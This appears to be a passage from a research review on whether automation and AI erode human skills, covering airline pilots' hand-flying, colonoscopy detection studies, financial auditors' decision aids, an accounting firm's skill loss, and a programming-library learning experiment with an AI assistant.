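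Three years later, the transport auditors found that the FAA could not tell whether airlines had followed this advice, because it had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, two analysed their own autopilot use. Two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew.

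Official tests did not reliably show how well pilots flew by hand, because pilots could use varying amounts of automation in them. One examiner told the auditors that most candidates switch on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the chance of a mistake. The FAA had already written a rule that added hand-flown arrivals and departures and flight with unreliable airspeed readings to pilots' training, but airlines did not have to follow it until 2019.

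The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that airlines need not follow, goes further than the 2013 alert by encouraging pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. The FAA also notes that accident and incident reports link errors in unusual situations to weak mental skills, which is consistent with Casner's results. It adds that familiar, repeated test exercises may not reveal a pilot's actual skill.

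The FAA advises airlines against setting quotas such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. The studies of pilots provide little basis for such a number. They indicate that pilots with more recent practice tend to fly better, but the researchers did not vary the amount of practice to find out how much is enough.

European regulators are more cautious about pilots practising hand-flying on passenger flights. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revised and equally non-binding bulletin, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) advises airlines to assess carefully when to allow it. The agency also advises them to monitor flight data for any loss of precision, so that they can weigh the drawbacks of hand-flying against its benefits. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except during take-off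 and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

American airline pilots have one binding minimum for recent experience. Under *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, a pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. All of these can be done in a suitable simulator, and the rule sets no minimum for flying by hand.

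The American minimum for landings is also low. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's comparison averaged 3.4 landings a month, about three times that minimum, and a quarter of them still flew outside the licensing limits.

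## Do clinicians get worse without AI after working with it?

Colonoscopy studies come closer than the pilot studies to showing people getting worse, because researchers have compared doctors' unassisted results from before and after they began working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

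Colonoscopies miss roughly a quarter of adenomas, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026). The AI tools in these studies mark suspected growths on the live camera picture as the doctor works. One study found that doctors' unassisted detection fell after they started using such a tool, and two others found no fall.

### A fall at four Polish clinics

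*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the AI switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the change and the three months after it. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it.

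The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. Before the AI arrived, they found an adenoma or a cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. After adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69).

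Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" in a comment published alongside it, Healthcare in Europe reported. Other doctors soon questioned whether the study was evidence of deskilling.

### Objections to the Polish study

Patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the later period were younger than those in the earlier period (a median age of 59, against 62) and more often men (45%, against 38%). Men have more adenomas and younger people have fewer, so these differences push the detection rate in opposite directions. Adjusting for them barely altered the result, but the age adjustment only sorted patients into under 60 and 60 or over. The researchers also did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

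Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. People from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways that nobody recorded. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, concludes in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that some of these differences probably remained after the adjustment.

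The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out. A doctor who withdraws it faster sees less. Unchanged withdrawal times after the AI arrived would have made hurrying a less likely explanation and a loss of skill a more plausible one.

With only 19 doctors, a few can have a large effect on the result. The five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The clinics that started with the highest rates also fell furthest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression could explain why some clinics fell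 further than others, but it less naturally explains why all four fell, including the two that started low.

Margondai and colleagues also object that the study's other measures of detection did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is weaker for the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a fall of about a fifth, similar to the fall in the detection rate, although the number varies so much between patients that a drop of this size could be chance. But the average number of advanced adenomas, which are large or have other features that make cancer more likely, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. If the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, they were probably missing small ones.

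Three of the researchers replied to their critics in the journal, alongside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that shares the study's title. The three researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect was real. They also suggested that the loss might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, because these flat, pale growths, which the study did not count, take more mental effort to find.

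### Lost skill, less effort or different patients

The timing makes it hard to believe that the doctors became worse at spotting adenomas. Each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies without AI before doing an average of 39 AI-assisted ones that the study counted. They also did nearly half of their colonoscopies in the later period without AI. Naval aviators were only slightly worse after a year without flying, so it would be surprising if doctors lost a fifth of their detection rate within about three months while still doing the task unaided several days a month.

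The doctors always knew whether the AI was on, so they might have looked less carefully when it was off, rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues favour a similar explanation, suggesting that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. That is a change in effort, even though the study's title calls it deskilling. Zhou mentions an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when AI was marking growths. If doctors carried that habit into days without AI, they would miss more growths, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

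A doctor who misses an adenoma may have lost the skill to find it or may not be looking hard enough. The result is the same for the patient, but the remedy differs. A clinic might restore effort by showing doctors their own detection rates, whereas lost skill would need practice.

A third possibility is that the doctors worked as well as ever and fewer of their patients had adenomas. Among patients in whom the doctors found any adenoma, they found 1.91 on average before the AI and 1.92 afterwards. If they had been overlooking more adenomas in all patients, that number should have dropped a little. This is weak evidence because the sample is small, and the figures are also compatible with a drop of about 0.3.

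Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors reallocate their skill. Once AI reliably points out growths, doctors may spend less attention on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure anything doctors might have done better, so it offers no evidence that they shifted their attention to something useful.

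### Thirteen doctors in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, ran a study better suited to the question. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and the researchers compared each doctor's performance across the phases. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

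Six of the doctors were experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies), and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more, instead of counting adenomas. Norway's national quality register uses this measure because it does not require laboratory results.

The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% after they lost it. Three of the six had higher rates at the end than at the start, and three had lower rates. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% after they lost it.

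The apparent lasting benefit in that 36.3% comes mostly from a change in which doctors did the colonoscopies. Three of the inexperienced doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in the final phase. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were about the same as before AI (an odds ratio of 1.03). The inexperienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some harm from AI.

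The experienced doctors are the better comparison with those in Poland, but AI does not seem to have helped them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been less willing to use it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If the experienced doctors mostly ignored the AI, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

### Do the two results conflict?

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

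| | Polish study | Norwegian study |
|---|---|---|
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while using AI on others | After AI had been removed |
| Colonoscopies with AI, per doctor | 39 | 181 (experienced), 93 (inexperienced) |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma or cancer, whatever its size | Any polyp of at least 5 mm, as judged by the doctor |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
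| Colonoscopies without AI, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| Detection without AI, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% (experienced), 31.9% and 36.3% (inexperienced) |
| Odds ratio, with 95% confidence interval | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for experienced, 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for inexperienced |

The Norwegian researchers calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a five-point change. The experienced doctors did more than 1,000 in every phase, which gave the study roughly a 90% chance of finding a six-point fall in their detection rate, the size of the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors did fewer than 688 in the final phase, so the result for them is less certain. The Polish researchers did not calculate a required sample size in advance.

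A smaller fall could still have gone undetected. The results for the experienced Norwegian doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A true fall of about four points would be within both studies' margins of error.

The studies could also both be right because they counted different things. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of 685 patients in which much of the benefit of AI came from finding adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors who use AI stop looking carefully for the smallest growths, the decline would show up in the Polish measure but mostly not in the Norwegian one. This would also explain why the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

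Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian averages cover dozens or hundreds of colonoscopies, so a dip that lasted a week or two would barely show in them. A temporary dip would still matter to an organisation whose automated checker fails without warning, because its staff would have to work without the checker that same day.

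A Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. The journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives their number as 53. Like the Polish doctors, they did colonoscopies both with and without AI throughout, but their unassisted detection did not decline over three years. It kept improving among those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed, and did not change significantly among those with lower rates.

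The Japanese study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, rather than assigning patients at random. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers in the group without AI. They suggested that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura gave the counts as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and thought that the patients had probably differed in ways the matching missed. If so, those differences could have affected the detection rates too. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some harm from AI.

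Together, the three studies make it unlikely that a few months of using AI leaves experienced doctors much worse at finding sizeable growths after they stop. They don't show whether doctors who still use AI on some days look less carefully on the days without it, or what happens after five or ten years.

Press coverage has been more confident. Two weeks after the Norwegian study appeared, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) presented the Polish result as showing how quickly AI can erode people's abilities, and did not mention the Norwegian one. Mori told the magazine that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. The article also cites a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but this worry is little evidence of whether their skills have faded.

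### Other medical specialties

There is very little direct evidence outside colonoscopy. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and based the review's main findings on nine studies. Only the Polish study measured doctors' unassisted work after routine use of AI. Sánchez chose the studies selectively and included neither the Norwegian nor the Japanese study, so the review may have missed others as well.

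Most studies in other specialties compare people with and without AI at about the same time. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight trainee radiologists assess 150 chest X-rays for lung damage from COVID-19 without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into their software. That comparison can show how much AI helps while a radiologist reads an X-ray, but not, by itself, what the radiologist can do alone after months of using it.

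The same is true of a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez describes. Doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors who could not scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors using GPT-4 evidently struggled to tell when its answers were better than their own. This is a serious problem for anyone supervising an AI, but it arose on first use and involved no loss of skill.

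Some writers treat such failures as deskilling. In the editorial *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) report that wrong AI suggestions lead radiologists and pathologists to raise more false alarms and abandon correct diagnoses. They describe these errors, and the fall in adenoma detection, as consistent with fading skill. But radiologists and pathologists make these errors while AI is advising them, which is automation bias. Vaishya and Vaish also say that detection fell when doctors returned to working without AI, but the Polish doctors never stopped using it, and the Norwegian doctors, who did, showed no significant fall.

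Trainees may respond differently from experienced doctors. For example, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own.

### Better with AI, worse without it

Like cockpit automation, AI may leave people better off overall even if it weakens unassisted skill. The best evidence of such a gain comes from a Swedish breast screening trial, whose final results appeared in 2026. Sánchez reports that the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported reading of their scans or standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it.

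Over the whole period between screenings, AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, with no more false alarms. Cancers surfaced between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. AI also cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A randomised trial of this size is much stronger evidence than any study of lost skill in medicine.

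The Swedish trial did not test how well radiologists would read alone after years of AI support. The 44% cut in reading means they get less practice. If standard reading without AI later fell from detecting 74% of cancers to 68% as a result, the clinic would still catch about 80% while the AI was running, and its records would show only an improvement. The loss would appear when the AI failed, or among the kinds of tumour it tends to overlook.

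A fall in unassisted detection can make AI look better, as it does in the Polish study. In the months after doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with its help and 22.4% without it, an apparent gain of about three percentage points. But before anyone used AI, they had found them in 28.4%. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took the study to indicate that AI "still spots more cancers overall", which is true only if the comparison leaves out the earlier period. The expert also referred to cancers rather than adenomas, and the study found too few cancers to compare.

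Budzyń and colleagues think that using AI may also have lowered doctors' unassisted detection rates in many trials of AI in colonoscopy. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If the doctors in those trials had already been using AI, their unassisted rate may have fallen before the trials began, and part of AI's apparent benefit would reflect that decline. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. The Norwegian and Japanese results also count against it, since unassisted detection did not decline in either.

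Zhou's hospital tested an AI tool for three months and stopped using it after finding no benefit. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when they used AI and 41.8% when they didn't. A trial could separate the benefit of AI from a decline in unassisted work by including a group of doctors who never use AI and measuring everyone's detection rate before the trial introduces it.

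## Has automation deskilled financial auditors?

A financial auditor's job is closer to overseeing AI than a pilot's or a doctor's is. A company draws up its own accounts, and an outside auditor checks them for errors and fraud, then gives a formal opinion. The auditor did not prepare the accounts, usually sees only part of the evidence and answers to a regulator for careless checking. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. In *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch*, a speech the PCAOB published in December 2025, its then acting chair, George Botic, pointed out that a junior auditor may be the only person at the firm who ever looks at an important document.

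Audit firms have given their staff software to guide audits since the 1990s, which is long enough for skills to fade. Auditors from firms whose software gives more guidance seem to know less when they work without it. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence from colonoscopy, because it comes from interviews and comparisons between firms. None of the main studies tested the same auditors before and after their firm introduced a tool.

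### From checklists to AI agents

Audit software typically stores auditing standards, the firm's policies, templates and instructions for each task, and it often controls the order of the work. In *Audit support systems and decision aids*, Dowling and Leech (2007) examined the systems of five international firms and defined their restrictiveness, broadly, as how far the software limits an auditor's choices.

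Auditors assess a company's internal controls, the safeguards it uses against error and fraud, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. Restrictive software has the auditor go through a fixed list of controls and mark whether each one is present. Less restrictive software may show a similar list but let the auditor write down whatever strengths and weaknesses they find. Regulation was one reason firms guided their staff more closely. In *A big 4 firm's use of information technology*, Dowling and Leech (2014) studied a system that one of the four largest accounting firms introduced in response to stricter regulation. The system was meant to steer the firm's teams towards following auditing standards and its own methods.

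Newer tools analyse the accounts themselves. Auditors have traditionally tested a sample of a company's transactions, but Botic noted that AI can sometimes analyse all of them, which makes unusual patterns less likely to be missed.

Audit firms are now adding generative AI. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, describes its possible roles. A language model may look up information, reason about it, draft or summarise documents, or criticise another model's output. In an agentic system, it also plans the work and coordinates the other components. An auditor approves or stops it at set points, and so oversees the AI as well as checking the client's accounts.

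### The theory of technology dominance

In the 1980s, large professional firms expected expert systems, programs that captured specialists' knowledge, to cut labour costs and spread expertise. About a decade later, the firms had almost entirely abandoned these systems. The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why, and to predict when such tools would help their users. The theory has eight propositions, and *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) added 19 more.

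The first four propositions concern when professionals rely on a tool, meaning they let its methods and results influence their own decision. Arnold and Sutton expected inexperienced people to rely on it most. Experienced people would rely on it if the task was complex, the tool was familiar, and it approached the problem much as they would.

Two further propositions concern immediate effects on decisions. The first is that users are at greater risk of deciding badly when a tool contains much more expertise than they have, because a novice may enter the wrong information and cannot tell whether the answer is reasonable. The second is that a tool should improve an expert's decisions if both contribute something and the expert keeps some control. Sutton and colleagues cite a study of bankruptcy specialists that fits both predictions. A decision aid made the novices more biased, whereas the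 experts used its advice to reduce their usual biases.

In their last two propositions, Arnold and Sutton predicted that auditors who used a tool for years would lose ability in the work it covered, and that a profession relying on such tools for a long time would stop advancing its own knowledge. In the 2022 version, expertise consists largely of recognising patterns learned from many earlier cases. If a tool does the detailed work in which people see those patterns, newcomers don't learn them and experts stop recalling them.

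Together, these propositions imply that using a tool erodes the expertise needed to use it safely. Sutton and colleagues describe how this could happen to an expert who can choose when to take part in a decision. The expert at first leaves only a few cases to the tool, then leaves more as trust grows and deadlines press, and eventually becomes as easy to mislead as a novice. Sutton and colleagues expect a greater loss of expertise when the tool does not show how it reaches its conclusions.

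Researchers have tested the theory's claims about reliance fairly well. According to Sutton and colleagues, an analysis of more than 100,000 credit-risk assessments strongly supported them. They acknowledge that loss of expertise is harder to study, because years may pass between an expert's first use of a tool and any decline. They also use "deskilling" both for losing a skill and for never gaining one, so evidence that supports the theory may come from auditors who never had the skill.

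### Testing auditors without their software

The most direct test is *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (Dowling, Leech and Moroney, 2008). The participants were auditors from three major international firms, all long-term users of their firm's audit support system. Working without it, they had to list the key business risks common to clients in an industry they knew. Auditors whose usual system gave little decision support listed more of the relevant risks than the others, as the researchers had predicted.

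As with the airline pilots, nobody assigned the auditors to their software at random, so some other difference between the three firms could explain the result. A firm that trusts its staff's judgement might choose less restrictive software and also recruit more knowledgeable people or train them better. Testing more auditors from the same three firms would make the averages more precise but would not remove this problem.

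According to Sutton and colleagues, the auditors had also spent their years of experience at firms with these systems. Nobody had scored them earlier. Those who listed fewer risks may have learned the job on restrictive software and never known about the risks they left out. That would be never-skilling, which experiments on learners can test more directly.

The task may have favoured auditors with less guidance, who presumably had more practice at thinking of risks unprompted, as the test required. Auditors used to prompts might have recognised the same risks in a client's accounts without being able to list them from memory. Listing risks also shows what an auditor knows, and only indirectly whether they would find an error. Dowling and colleagues called the study exploratory and its evidence preliminary.

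Restrictive software can also mislead people while they use it, which is automation bias rather than a loss of skill. In a 2011 experiment by Seow, which Sutton and colleagues describe, people using a more restrictive system were much more likely to miss weaknesses in a company's controls that the system did not prompt them to consider.

Axelsen (2012), in *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, interviewed 19 senior auditors in three offices and analysed the transcripts with text-analysis software. Greater dependence on decision aids and longer use of them were associated with less knowledge, both of facts and of how to do the work. But these associations come from what auditors said in interviews, which did not measure their skill. An auditor who believes that software has weakened the profession may report more dependence and less knowledge.

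In Dowling and Leech's 2014 study, junior auditors thought they were better than their predecessors because the system made tasks easy. Their more experienced colleagues doubted that the juniors could perform without it. Experienced people in many professions doubt newcomers, so these doubts alone are weak evidence. But Sutton and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Stensjö in which junior auditors themselves admitted that they did not really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks.

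### An accounting firm drops its software

The most detailed account of lost skill in this field concerns accountants who prepare figures, rather than auditors who check them. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. One team there keeps records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. Accountants spread the loss in value of these assets over several years as depreciation. In AccComp's country, an asset's depreciation in the accounts may differ from its depreciation in the tax return. Somebody has to track the difference every year, because a mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace.

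In 2008, AccComp bought software that took over most of this work. The accountants entered each asset's price and chose a depreciation method, and the software calculated the rest and produced reports that looked like the official tax form. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed. Sue, an experienced accountant, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

The managers knew that their staff needed to keep some expertise, and the firm had several safeguards. The table shows what became of them.

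| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| The software could show how it had processed the data | The accountants rarely looked |
| One accountant attended outside training and taught the others | The others did not have to attend outside training, and one of them, Amy, often tuned out during the internal sessions |
| Accountants were responsible for checking reports before the tax office received them | They sent the reports without examining them |
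| The tax office asked about unclear items | Its questions became rare, and another accountant, Mary, pasted in the answers that the software suggested |

The loss stayed hidden because the software's reports were correct, so neither clients nor the tax office had reason to complain, and nobody tested the accountants' own knowledge. John, the team leader, said that while they had the software, they had not recognised that they could lose skills. AccComp saw only what Dana's employer sees when the checker is working.

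Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. Relying on the software makes the work easier and gives people less reason to pay attention. As their skills fade, the work becomes harder to do by hand and they need the software more. Good results also gave managers little reason to enforce training.

In 2015, managers replaced the software with a single system for all the firm's accounting. It had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The one colleague with outside training objected and left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences in depreciation, because the accountants had not known that the old software had been doing it for them.

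AccComp had to bring in consultants from the software supplier to reconstruct the figures. One client asked how it could trust the firm's numbers. When Carol, who ran the unit, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

The accountants relearned the work by studying old records to find out how the software had calculated depreciation. They read its manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and worked through example cases. The firm made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. Commercial pilots who had lost proficiency regained it in about two hours. The accountants probably took longer partly because they also had to learn tax rules that had changed while they were not following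 them. They also got little immediate feedback, since some of their mistakes came to light only months later.

This case is better evidence that a firm can overlook a loss of skill than of how large the loss is. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, only some of whom handled fixed assets. The researchers first heard about the problem after the software was no longer in use, and nobody ever measured the accountants' skills. Sutton and colleagues write that the staff had fallen to about the level of advanced novices, but no test supports such a precise description.

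Amy and Mary had also joined the team around the time the software arrived and had never known as much as Sue, so part of AccComp's problem was never-skilling. But Sue, who had 15 years at the firm, also felt uncertain how to do the task without the software. The software worked correctly until managers removed it, so the case does not show whether the accountants would have caught its mistakes. The answer Carol received suggests that at least one of them would have struggled to.

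### Regulators on auditors who use AI

The FRC published its guidance in March 2026, and its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), called it the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The FRC mentions that human knowledge and expertise could erode over time, but treats this as a risk to the organisation, and the guidance covers only risks to the quality of audits that use AI. The FRC may have chosen this scope because it wrote for the technical teams that develop firms' AI tools.

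The risk that auditors lose skill is hard to separate from the risk that audit quality falls. The FRC warns that an agentic system's output could go wrong if an auditor approves a step without enough technical knowledge, or because of automation bias. In another of its examples, an AI tool searches contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections, and an auditor mistakes the result for a complete summary. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists human review as one of four kinds of protection against poor output, alongside system design, certification and staff education. If auditors' knowledge fades, that review will catch fewer mistakes and audit quality will fall.

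In the United States, Botic has been more direct about the problem. In the PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a November 2025 speech, he called the possible erosion of auditors' critical thinking and professional scepticism a significant challenge. Professional scepticism is the habit of questioning what a client says and looking for evidence against it. A month later he added that junior auditors would need new ways to gain these skills. He was giving his own views, not the board's.

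Botic cited two studies on critical thinking, both involving students. In one, university students who used language models for writing and research put in less mental effort and reasoned less well than those who used ordinary search. The other was a study of essay writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These studies are reasons for concern, but they show little about auditors with professional training and legal duties, or about whether a skill fades over years.

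Some people at the PCAOB worry more about holding technology back. *Leading with Clarity* (2025), another PCAOB speech to the same advisory group, warned that the regulator must not inadvertently discourage useful technology. When the PCAOB asked the public in 2026 what its priorities should be, it received dozens of letters urging it to put AI near the top, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). Existing standards still largely govern the AI tools that American auditors use, according to CalCPA, a professional body for accountants in California.

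Generative AI has probably not been in use long enough to change experienced auditors much. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that audit firms are beginning to use it on real audits, but that much of the market is holding off on spending significant money.

### Do auditors gain more than they lose?

Defenders of audit software reply that it makes audits more consistent and leaves people more time for judgement. For *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people in 2025 or earlier, seven of them audit partners, and often heard this argument. One senior partner said auditors still needed to make decisions when using AI. Another said the purpose was quality and consistency, not lower costs. The firms hoped to limit deskilling by training staff, using AI only for narrow tasks and leaving its use optional.

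The argument is partly persuasive. No unassisted auditor could examine every transaction of a large company, so firms may reasonably accept some loss of skill at testing small samples by hand. Botic also reported in his December speech that inspectors' early results for 2025 showed fewer serious deficiencies at the largest US firms than in 2024. But inspectors examine work that auditors did with their usual software, so their findings do not show how well the same auditors could work without it.

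Consistency also has a drawback if every team uses the same list. All the teams may then miss a risk that isn't on it, as Seow's experiment suggests, whereas auditors working more freely would probably not all overlook the same risk. At the firms in Seethamraju and Hecimovic's study, AI is optional only in a limited sense, because managers who don't use it have to explain why. The interviewees described their own firms' precautions, and nobody tested whether these worked.

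The benefit of saved time depends on how people use it. One AccComp accountant thought the time saved by automation could go towards understanding the subject more deeply, but the accountants who handled fixed assets spent it on other tasks and stopped keeping up with the tax rules. Auditors may also need the routine work that software removes in order to develop judgement. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite research by Samiolo and colleagues, who found that auditors need experience of low-value tasks to use AI well on more valuable ones. Today's partners gained that experience before AI could do those tasks, but their junior staff may not get it.

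## Can people who learn with AI from the start become able checkers?

Part of the problem at AccComp was never-skilling: the newer accountants had never fully learned the work that the software did. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) discuss never-skilling in medical education, grouping it with deskilling and mis-skilling, or acquiring a flawed skill that passes for a real one. The earliest works they cite for these terms are the review by Abdulnour and colleagues and an article by Berzin and Topol, both from 2025.

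Never-skilling is harder to fix than deskilling. Lapsed pilots can regain their proficiency within hours, but someone who never learned to fly needs the full training. Never-skilling is also harder to detect, because a newcomer has no earlier score to compare against and cannot remember having been better. Novices judge their own skill poorly even without AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students examining simulated patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated their own performance.

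In experiments, people usually learn less when AI does the task for them. When they do the work themselves and use AI for hints or explanations, they learn about as much as people without it, and sometimes more. Most of the experiments were short, though, and few tested whether learners could find errors.

### An hour with a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested skills that code reviewers need. They recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone could search the web and read the instructions. They had 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

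The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a research fellow. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap is large, with the average AI user scoring about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the hand-coding group. The study had so few people that the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance.

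The gap was widest on debugging and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read code during the tasks, but the hand coders ran into more errors (typically three, compared with one) and had to fix them. Someone who checks AI-written code has to work out why it fails, so debugging is an important skill for them to learn. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and each type of question made up only part of a 14-question quiz.

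More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the hand coders scored higher at every level of experience. Never-skilling can therefore affect experienced people too, whenever their work requires them to learn something new. For example, an overseer who has reviewed code for a decade may fail to learn a system their company has just adopted.

How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

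| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
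| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

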